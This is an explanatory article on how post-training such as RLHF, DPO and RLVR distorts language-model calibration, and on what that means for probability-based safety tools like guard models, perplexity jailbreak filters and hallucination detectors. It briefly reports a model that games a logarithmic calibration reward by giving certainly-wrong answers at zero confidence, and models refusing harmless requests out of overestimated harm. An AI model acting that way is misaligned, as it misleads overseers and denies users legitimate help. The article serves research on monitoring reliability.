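# How preference tuning affects safety tools that read token probabilities

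## Token probabilities, calibration and the tools that rely on them

A large language model generates text by giving a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and then picking one. These token probabilities take little extra computation to collect and look like a measure of confidence, so many safety tools use them as one. A tool may withhold an answer to which the model gave a low probability, flag it as a likely fabrication, or reject a prompt because its wording is improbable. But after a chat model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on human preferences and other rewards, which changes the probabilities. Whether a tool still works after this training depends on which properties of the probabilities it relies on.

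### From raw scores to a confidence

The network's last layer outputs one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 4, 2 and 1. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If we divide the scores by 2 first, the probabilities are closer together, at about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The divisor is called the temperature. Temperature scaling fits this one number on questions with known answers, which makes the probabilities less or more extreme.

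An answer of several tokens still needs a single score. The probability of the whole string is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the text so far. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each also give about 0.36, although the model was close to certain at every step. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) attributes this length bias to sequence likelihood. The usual fix is the geometric mean, which gives 0.71 for the short answer and 0.95 for the long one. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, is the inverse of that mean, or 1.41 and 1.05 here. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) also uses the arithmetic mean, which a single improbable token moves less. These averages remove the length bias, but they are harder to interpret. The product is the probability of that exact string, whereas a geometric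 mean of 0.71 is not the probability of any event, and there is no reason to expect it to equal the chance that the answer is right.

Entropy, −Σ p log p, depends on the whole probability distribution, not just the chosen token. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Tools often average it over the tokens of an answer. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish confidence, which estimates the chance that a specific answer is correct, from uncertainty, which measures the spread over all possible answers. Entropy measures uncertainty. It can exceed 1, so its calibration can be assessed only after fitting a function that converts it into a probability.

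A model's token probabilities depend on several stages of training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token of a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training and produces a tuned model, usually with "chat" or "instruct" in its name. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the next-token training on example answers to instructions. Preference tuning then makes the model more likely to give answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers people choose, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers labelled with people's preferences. For mathematics and code, developers often add reinforcement learning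 with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. Tuned models tend to be less well calibrated than their base models.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Hu and colleagues write this as Pr(C = 1 | S = t) = t for every t, where S is the score and C = 1 means the answer is right. Calibration does not imply a low error rate, since a calibrated model is still wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

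Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces this to one number. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.8 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
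| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.115. The model is overconfident in the upper two bins and underconfident in the lowest, and ECE counts both as error. If all 100 answers were in a single bin, the two would partly cancel, and the ECE would be 0.095, the difference between the average confidence of 0.765 and the accuracy of 0.67. The choice of bins also affects ECE on real data. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) measured the ECE of a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, as 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10.

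The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a confidence of 0.5 on every answer always gives 0.25. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also rewards discrimination, meaning how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination alone is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on how the answers are ranked. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

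A confidence score can discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers and still be badly calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model is right half the time and gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.85 would remove every error. But its ECE is 0.45, because the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 for the right answers and 0.8 for the wrong ones, and its Brier score is 0.325. A score that is always 0.5 would have an ECE of zero and a better Brier score, but it would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer can fix the first score by relabelling 0.9 as 1 and 0.8 as 0, but no relabelling would make the constant score informative.

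A milder version of this occurs in practice. Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence signals from five small Qwen2.5 models, an open-weight family from Alibaba, on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Verbalized confidence, which the model states in its output, had an ECE of 0.037, better than the 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But agreement had a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171) and twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032), which is the part of the Brier score that measures how far accuracy varies from bin to bin. Verbalized confidence got its low ECE by staying near the average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, its calibrated values never exceeded 0.50. Before calibration, the models gave a confidence of 90 or more out of 100 in 87% of their responses. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the sizes of these gaps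 may not carry over to larger ones.

A model's predictions can also separate the questions it can answer from those it can't while being poorly calibrated. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model on trivia questions to predict whether it would know the answer. On mathematics and code problems, its predictions still separated those it could solve from those it could not, but they were poorly calibrated. Calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the model, so good calibration on trivia is weak evidence of good calibration on medical questions.

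*EpiCaR* (2026) describes AUROC as invariant to temperature. That holds exactly for questions with two possible answers. With more options, temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence, because the top answer's probability depends on how many other answers there are as well as on its lead over each. I expect this effect to be small in most cases.

Researchers disagree about whether to report calibration or ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC, a ranking metric, less useful for deployment because it ignores whether scores match the actual chance of being correct. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and a metric that depends on scale would give a low score to a signal that still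 ranks answers well. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, found 146 papers that test uncertainty scores against correctness, and 81 of them, more than half, report only ranking metrics. Those 81 papers don't show developers whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being correct, which matters more for some tools than for others.

### Four families of tool

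An abstention rule releases an answer only if its confidence passes a threshold. Otherwise the system declines, runs a search or hands the question to a person. If the threshold is 0.9 and the model is calibrated, at most 10% of the released answers are wrong. If accuracy above the threshold is only 70%, 1,000 released answers contain 300 errors, where the operator expected no more than 100. The operator could not detect this from the scores alone. Calibration is necessary if the operator treats a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being correct. An operator with labelled questions can instead look for the score above which errors stay under 10%. This requires only that the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones and do not shift later. Calibrated scores that do not separate correct answers from wrong ones are safe under an abstention rule but not very useful. With the calibrated values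 of verbalized confidence in the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, a 0.9 threshold would have released no answers in nine of the ten combinations.

Hallucination detectors flag answers that are likely to be false. Some use the probability or entropy of the answer's tokens. Others sample several answers and compute semantic entropy, which measures how much their meanings vary. Both kinds only need to rank answers by how likely they are to be false, though detectors that raise an alarm also need a threshold. They assume that a model spreads its probability more widely when it is wrong. This assumption can fail however the probabilities are scaled, because a question may have several right answers or the model may give the same wrong answer every time.

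*Why Don't You Know?* tested the first of these weak points with 539 sets of matched questions.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) scores methods of detecting wrong answers by their prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for discarding answers at random and 1 for discarding all the wrong ones first. Sequence probability scored 0.580 on questions with one right answer and 0.417 on versions with several. Mean token entropy fell from 0.593 to 0.405, and the detectors based on sampling also fell. All five models were tuned, so these results do not show how much of the weakness comes from tuning.

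A perplexity filter computes the perplexity of an incoming prompt and blocks the prompt if it scores above a set limit. This can catch the strings of near-random characters that automated attacks append to a harmful request. The prompt is not an answer that can be right or wrong, so calibration in the sense above does not apply. The filter relies instead on ordinary prompts continuing to score below the limit and attacks above it. Suppose the limit is 100 and ordinary prompts score up to 60. If the operator switches to a scoring model that doubles every perplexity, the ranking of prompts stays the same, but ordinary prompts now score up to 120 and the filter starts blocking some of them.

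The last family of tools reads the probability of a label. A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and its probability for the token "unsafe" serves as a score. Kadavath and colleagues used the same method to have a model check its own answers. They showed the model an answer it had proposed, asked whether the answer was true, and read the probability of "True", which they call P(True). Accuracy rose when they kept only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5. These classifiers avoid the problems of length and wording because the decision depends on a single token. A guard model with a fixed cut-off must rank harmful text above harmless text, and its scores must not shift after the operator chooses the cut-off. An operator who treats a score of 0.2 as a one-in-five risk, and weighs it against the cost of a human review, also needs the scores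 to be calibrated.

Hu and colleagues say that safety filters and hallucination detectors must themselves be calibrated. A tool with a fixed cut-off needs only that the right threshold stay the same, but this weaker requirement is easy to violate and the violation is hard to see. In the earlier example, the model gives right answers a score of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8, and the threshold is 0.85. If an update adds 0.08 to every score, right answers get 0.98 and wrong ones 0.88, so every wrong answer now passes. The AUROC is still 1, and the ECE is still 0.45 because the gap between score and accuracy shrinks for right answers by as much as it grows for wrong ones. Post-training can shift scores in this way. Comparing AUROC and ECE before and after would miss the shift, but applying the old threshold to the new scores and counting the errors would catch it.

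### Token-level, semantic and verbalized calibration

A model produces more than one kind of confidence, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that one kind can be calibrated while another is not. A model is calibrated at the token level if, among tokens it gives a probability of 0.7, 70% actually come next. This is enough for a tool that reads answers to multiple-choice questions, because the whole answer is a single letter. It is not enough for open questions, where the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each string has only part of the probability that belongs to the shared answer.

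Semantic calibration groups answers by meaning, so different phrasings of the same answer count together. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers at temperature 1, have another language model reduce each to a short standard form, and use the share of the most common form as the confidence. If seven out of ten samples reduce to "Paris", the semantic confidence is 0.7. If the model is semantically calibrated, its most common answer is right for 70% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7. The method requires many samples per question, and grouping mistakes affect the score.

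Verbalized calibration compares accuracy with the confidence written in a model's output, such as "90% sure". That statement is a string of tokens, so training can change it without changing the probabilities of the answer it describes. It is also the only one of these numbers ordinary users see.

Hu and colleagues instead classify miscalibration by what the model's behaviour should match. Probabilistic miscalibration means that the model doesn't follow a distribution specified by the prompt. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. Semantic miscalibration is a mismatch between the model's confidence in a claim and the claim's correctness. Distributional miscalibration means that the outputs cover too little of the range of valid responses, as when stories repeat the same few clichés. Metacognitive miscalibration means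 that the model misjudges its own competence, which leads it to answer when it should look something up, or to refuse a harmless request because it implicitly overestimates the harm.

"Semantic" has a broader meaning here than Nakkiran and colleagues give it, since it covers confidence in a claim measured by any signal, including a stated percentage. Abstention rules and hallucination detectors both depend on this kind of confidence. A guard model's errors are closest to the metacognitive kind, and perplexity filters do not fit any of the four facets well. Hu and colleagues describe the framework as diagnostic, not causal, and expect the facets to overlap. One overlap is important for detectors that rely on sampling, because when training narrows the range of a model's outputs, repeated samples agree more often whether or not they are right. A detector that measures agreement will then give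 higher confidence scores with no gain in accuracy.

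## Why next-token training calibrates a model and reward training need not

Base models are often semantically calibrated, even though nobody trains them to be. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining loss, which a model can reduce by correcting any gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Reward training has a different objective, which can make an answer more or less probable for reasons unrelated to how likely it is to be right.

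### Calibration as a by-product of prediction

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss, the negative log of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If an answer follows a question 60% of the time, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.6, so a perfect learner would be calibrated. Real models are not perfect learners, and the loss applies to exact strings, while semantic calibration is about meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument avoids both problems because it assumes only that certain simple corrections cannot improve the model.

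A collapsing function, B, sorts every possible answer string into one of a finite number of classes, such as all the wordings of "Paris". The model's confidence is the total probability of the strings in its most probable class.

The corrections are exponential tilts. A tilt adds a number w(z) to the log probability of each string z and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1 again:

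p′(z) = p(z) exp(w(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(w(z′))

Only a narrow family of tilts matters for calibration. Each adds a number that depends only on the model's confidence to the log probability of every string in the largest class, and adds nothing to the others. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7. Subtracting 0.44 from the log probability of every string in the largest class lowers the confidence on those questions to 0.6. Relative probabilities within the class and outside it stay the same, so only the part of the loss that depends on the class changes, falling from 0.696 to 0.673. If the model had been right on 70% of those questions, any tilt of this kind would have raised the loss.

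A model is locally loss-optimal if no tilt in the family lowers its expected loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when it is locally loss-optimal on them, whatever B is. At a given level of confidence, a small tilt of size t changes the expected loss by about t × (confidence − accuracy). If confidence and accuracy differ, a small tilt in one direction lowers the loss, so a locally loss-optimal model must be calibrated. Conversely, if the model is calibrated, the slope of the loss is zero at t = 0, and because the loss is convex in t, no tilt of any size lowers it. A more general version of the theorem shows that a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to locally loss-optimal.

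### The steps without a proof

The theorem does not show that any real model is locally loss-optimal. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues rely on an informal assumption that a pretrained model has already learned any easily learned tilt that would lower its loss. Błasiok and colleagues, whose work they build on, proved a weaker result in 2024. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then those corrections cannot lower the loss of the best network in a slightly larger family, though training may not find that network.

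Whether the assumption holds also depends on how developers train the model. Image classifiers usually minimize the same loss, yet some are severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to developers who watch accuracy and keep training after the loss on test data has started to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss and stop earlier.

Another gap is whether the tilts are easy to learn. A language model produces one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers more likely, it has to adjust its first token according to how often each possible beginning leads to Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small extra circuit can carry out any tilt in the family if the model can compute, at each point in an answer, the probability of ending up in its largest class. The proof shows that a network can represent such a circuit, but it is only a conjecture that training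 would easily find one. Their experiments use a simpler condition, under which a base model should be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it does not know which answer is right.

### Three predictions

Base models should therefore be semantically calibrated when they answer directly, in one word or a full sentence. Reward training may break this calibration, because the theorem relies on the cross-entropy loss. Supervised fine-tuning also uses that loss, so it should do less damage than RLHF, DPO or RLVR. Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, may also break calibration. On a hard mathematics problem, a model usually cannot predict its final answer before reasoning through the problem, so the tilts are no longer easy to learn. The paper's experiments fit all three predictions.

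Some of these predictions are easier to refute than others. A base model that could easily predict its own answers but was still badly calibrated would count against the theory. A well-calibrated RLHF model would not, because the theory doesn't rule out calibration after reward training, though it gives no reason to expect it. The theory also covers only questions that resemble the pretraining text, so bad calibration on other questions would not count against it. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. That restriction seems reasonable, but a critic would want to know in advance which question sets qualify.

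*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) objects that the experiments cover only short, single-step answers and leave multi-step reasoning open. This is a little unfair, since the experiments include chain-of-thought answers to mathematics problems. But every answer in them reduces to a number, a name or a short phrase, so the theory remains untested on long answers that make many claims.

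### What reward training aims for

RLHF usually rewards a model for good answers and charges it for moving away from the model it started from, called the reference model. If π(y) is the new probability of answer y, π_ref(y) the old one and r(y) the reward, training maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, the best strategy is always to give the answer with the highest reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. Pure reward maximization would give the first answer every time.

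With the penalty, the optimum has a simple form. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities sum to 1. It follows that log π_ref(y) = log π*(y) − r(y)/β + log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reward terms and leaves β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*. The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(r/β). Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this result in 2023.

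This is another exponential tilt, with w = r/β. The reward determines this tilt, whereas in pretraining a tilt is useful only if it helps predict the data. If the reference model is calibrated, a tilt that changes its confidence without changing its accuracy by the same amount makes it miscalibrated.

The tilt can be very large. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. With β at 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer that starts with a nonzero probability keeps one. That is true, but a detector that draws ten samples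 cannot distinguish a probability of 1 in 22,000 from zero.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that these are calibrated. Each answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test. Two different rewards would change the probabilities as follows:

| Answer | Before | Reward tracks likelihood | Reward adds 1.5β to B |
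| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In the middle case, the reward is 1.5β times the log of the old probability. The tilt therefore multiplies each old probability p by p^1.5, giving p^2.5 before rescaling. The model becomes overconfident, assigning 0.84 to an answer that is right 60% of the time, but the order of the answers does not change. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2.5 takes the 2.5th root and rescales, which recovers the old probabilities exactly.

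Rewards plausibly track likelihood because annotators prefer familiar text, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling*. They write the reward as an answer's true usefulness plus α times the log of its base-model probability. If several answers are equally useful, training on this reward raises their base-model probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, with each pair matched on prompt and correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful, and α came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. The positive estimates are good evidence for the bias, but their size does not carry over to the formula, because they are based on the average log probability per token and the formula uses that of the whole answer.

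The exact temperature correction also depends on each answer being one token. Suppose the model can word answer A in six ways, each with probability 0.1, and has one wording each for B and C, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Raising every string's probability to the power 2.5 and renormalizing gives A about 0.27, B 0.69 and C 0.04. A falls from first place to second, even though the reward only made likely strings more likely. A temperature applied to whole strings could still reverse this, but a temperature applied to the total for each meaning could not, because it cannot change the order of the totals. Detectors that count how often samples agree measure only these totals.

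The right-hand case in the table shows the same problem in a simpler form. The reward adds 1.5β to answer B, perhaps because it sounds more agreeable, and the tilt multiplies B's probability by e^1.5, or about 4.5. B's probability is now 0.66, but B is still right only 30% of the time. B remains the most probable answer at every positive temperature. Even an infinite temperature would give all three answers 0.33, which is still too high for B. The same change would be an improvement if the reward favoured B because annotators knew it was right. The arithmetic is identical in both cases, so distinguishing a bias from a correction requires a test on questions with known answers.

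Comparing the gaps between the options' log probabilities before and after tuning can distinguish the two cases. If the reward only tracks likelihood, every gap grows by the same factor. If the factors vary widely, a single temperature will not be enough to reverse the change.

### Reward models that score confident wording higher

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined reward models as a possible cause of overconfidence. They took responses that people had chosen or rejected in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and appended invented confidence scores. The reward models consistently rated a response with a score from 7 to 10 higher than an identical copy with a score from 0 to 3, whether people had chosen or rejected that response. They also compared models before and after preference tuning on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The models'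 stated confidences were spread over the scale before tuning and mostly near the top afterwards.

If this bias is the cause, stated confidence should rise whether or not the answer is right, and removing the bias should bring it down again. Leng and colleagues tested a version of this by training the reward model further, so that it would give higher scores to high confidence on chosen responses and to low confidence on rejected ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters then had an ECE 6.44 percentage points lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher than after ordinary RLHF. In a control run with the same confidence prompts but the old reward model, calibration was worse. This is strong evidence that the bias causes overconfidence, because calibration improved when they changed how the reward model scored confidence.

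The bias may be more against hedging than in favour of certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports an average reward of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with words that stress certainty and −1.86 for hedged ones. Human annotators also marked down hedging but did not favour emphatic wording. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds overconfidence among the biases of state-of-the-art reward models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests how such a bias could arise without any fault in the annotators. If a base model's correct answers also tend to sound confident, the reward model will learn to reward a confident tone.

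Rewarding confident wording may not directly affect tools that read token probabilities, but it can affect them indirectly. Suppose a model gives its first answer 60% of the time and hedges in a fifth of those cases, and gives its second answer 40% of the time and hedges in three fifths. If training removes all the hedged strings and rescales the rest, the probability of the first answer rises from 0.60 to 0.75. Repeated samples then agree more often, even though the reward targeted only the wording. This effect would matter most for models that hedge more on their less likely answers. The results of Leng and colleagues are about stated confidence and do not show how large the effect is.

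### Preference collapse

Reward training can also exaggerate people's preferences even when the reward model represents them perfectly. Xiao and colleagues derive this from the formula for the optimum. For two answers and β = 1, the tuned model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds from human preferences. If people prefer one answer by 70% to 30% and the reference model gives it 90% of the two answers' combined probability, the tuned model gives it about 95%. The tuned model would match the human 70% only if the reference model gave both answers equal probability. As the reference probability approaches 0 or 1, the human preference makes less difference. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse.

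A smaller β makes the tuned model's probabilities more extreme, even when the reference model is neutral. At β = 0.1, tuning raises the 70:30 preference odds to the tenth power, which gives the preferred answer a probability of more than 0.999.

When researchers drew pairs of random responses from Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and OPT (1.3 billion), the reference probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1. They suspect that the length bias of string probabilities is part of the reason, which makes the result hard to apply to multiple-choice questions, where every answer is one letter. They also developed a regularizer that matches human preferences in theory. For Llama 2, a version adapted to natural text reduced the divergence between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. A model that matches human preferences can still be miscalibrated, because 70% of people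 can prefer a wrong answer.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) propose in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that preference tuning harms calibration because models that learn to put nearly all their probability on one of two responses also put nearly all of it on one option in a multiple-choice question, whether or not that option is right. The preference-tuned models they tested had ECEs between 14% and 20%.

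If preference collapse causes the overconfidence, confidence should jump when preference tuning begins and rise on wrong answers as well as right ones. High confidence on wrong answers fits this explanation, but it would also fit a reward for typical text or confident wording. The 2025 paper's repair, further fine-tuning on questions from the relevant field, does not identify the cause either, because it could reduce overconfidence whatever the cause. A better test would train one model with the preference-matching regularizer and another with the usual KL penalty, then compare their ECEs on multiple-choice questions. If both were equally overconfident, preference collapse would be a poor explanation.

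### Correctness rewards and the single best guess

RLVR uses no annotators, so annotators' taste for familiar text and dislike of hedging cannot directly explain its effects. The problem is the reward itself, which favours putting all the probability on the best guess. Suppose the calibrated model with answers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 receives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it samples from its own probabilities, it is right 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), but if it always gives the most probable answer, it is right 60% of the time. Cross-entropy loss, by contrast, favours leaving the probabilities as they are.

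The formula for the optimum gives the size of the effect. Over many such questions the expected rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and with β = 0.1 the probabilities become about 0.975, 0.024 and 0.001, although the first answer is still right only 60% of the time. This falls between the two cases in the table, because the order is intact and a temperature of about 4.5 nearly restores the original probabilities, giving 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13.

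*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found a rise of this kind in Qwen3-8B after it was trained on mathematics problems with a reward for correctness only. The model's average confidence on problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Its accuracy improved, but it also became very confident in its wrong answers.

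The result of training depends on the path to the optimum as well as the optimum itself. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio at the optimum when training includes a KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the path when training maximizes expected reward alone. Each answer's update is proportional to its current probability, so the likelier of two equally good answers gets the larger update and pulls further ahead. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects these compatible results. With a very small β, the optimum is the base model restricted to correct answers, with their proportions intact. A real network may not be able to represent that distribution, but it can easily learn to repeat one correct answer, and training tends to move toward that behavior.

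A model can get stuck on a wrong answer in the same way. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) shows that if a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, every sample earns zero reward, so the gradient is zero and the reward does not move the model away from its error.

If models become overconfident because reward training doesn't penalize confident errors, adding a penalty should help. A model that became just as overconfident with a suitable penalty would be evidence against this explanation. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes asking a model to state its confidence and combining the correctness reward with a Brier score for that confidence. In a toy task, a model trained this way was right 34.4% of the time with an ECE of 0.02. With a logarithmic score instead, the model learned to give an answer that was certain to be wrong and state a confidence of 0, which is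 perfectly calibrated but useless. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a penalty closer to what sampling-based detectors measure, by rewarding agreement among sampled answers only to the extent that it goes with correctness.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone does not depend on the confidence a model states, so it pushes that confidence neither up nor down. RLVR should therefore inflate answer probabilities more directly than stated confidence, while a reward model that penalizes expressed doubt should inflate stated confidence more directly than answer probabilities. A model trained with only one of these rewards would be a good test of this.

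### Narrowing that begins before any reward

Rewards do not fully explain why outputs become narrower. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured how varied a model's answers were after each stage of training, on 15 tasks. A reasoning model and an instruct model both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The reasoning model lost most of its diversity in SFT, before it had received any reward, and the instruct model lost most of it in DPO. A third model, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. Rewards did narrow the outputs in some cases. On GSM8K, the instruct model lost 37% of the base model's diversity during reinforcement learning.

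The large loss of variety in SFT is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' findings. If the example answers are all alike, a model that gives similar answers predicts them well and can be calibrated on similar questions, though it may still be overconfident elsewhere. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that post-trained models can also produce outputs that are more diverse than the data they should match, depending on the model and dataset. In those cases, a correction that always raises the temperature would make the mismatch worse.

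## Base and tuned versions of the same model compared

The most direct way to measure how post-training changes token probabilities is to give a base model and its tuned version the same questions. The two share an architecture and a pretraining run, so any difference comes from post-training or from the prompt. In most of these comparisons, the tuned model is more confident and worse calibrated, often with little change in accuracy. Their results differ on which stage of training is responsible.

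### GPT-4 and Vicuna

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. It compared the probability the model gave each option with how often options at that probability were right. The two matched closely before post-training, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, but the ECE was 0.074 afterwards. The base and RLHF versions did about equally well on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, averaging 73.7% and 74.0%.

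An ECE of 0.074 is worse than it sounds, because OpenAI scored all four options, which compresses the scale. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one option every time and is right on 86% of the questions. Its chosen options, a quarter of the total, have a gap of 0.14. The other three quarters have a confidence of 0 and are correct about 4.7% of the time. The ECE is 0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.047, or 0.07, which is half of what it would be if only the chosen answers counted. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the whole of MMLU, so 0.074 may be close to the worst an overconfident model could do. This comparison is rough because OpenAI did not give the accuracy on the questions it plotted.

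He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, ran similar tests on open models. On MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, the 33-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 averaged 58% confidence. Vicuna, a chat model made by fine-tuning it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, averaged 76% confidence with nearly the same accuracy. Vicuna had no preference tuning, so training on a reward cannot have directly caused the rise.

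He and colleagues also compared Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters with their chat versions on seven tasks, including logic puzzles, toxicity detection and film reviews. Every tuned model had a higher average ECE across the tasks than its base model. The difference in calibration remained among the larger models, even though the difference in accuracy shrank or reversed.

A model's calibration can vary widely between subjects in the same benchmark, which an average doesn't show. On MMLU, Llama 2 Chat 70B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5% in high-school government and politics, 31% in professional law, 35% in virology and 37% in moral scenarios. An operator who checked only the first subject would have greatly underestimated the error in the other three.

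The prompt also affects the comparison. With no examples to follow, base models were underconfident, because they gave much of their probability to tokens that were not answer letters. He and colleagues write the probability of a letter as a product:

p(letter) = p(letter | the answer starts with a letter) × p(the answer starts with a letter)

If a model is 80% confident in answer A but would start its reply with a letter only half the time, A gets a probability of 0.4. Worked examples mostly remove this effect in base models, as does ending the prompt with an opening bracket, which makes the next token almost certain to be a letter. The tuned models were overconfident with or without examples. Testing the base model without examples can therefore make it look worse than it is and hide some of the damage from tuning.

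### Six recent pairs on multiple-choice questions

Tuned models normally receive their prompts in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The template itself might cause some of the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested this by running each tuned model twice on MMLU, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with the template.

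| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
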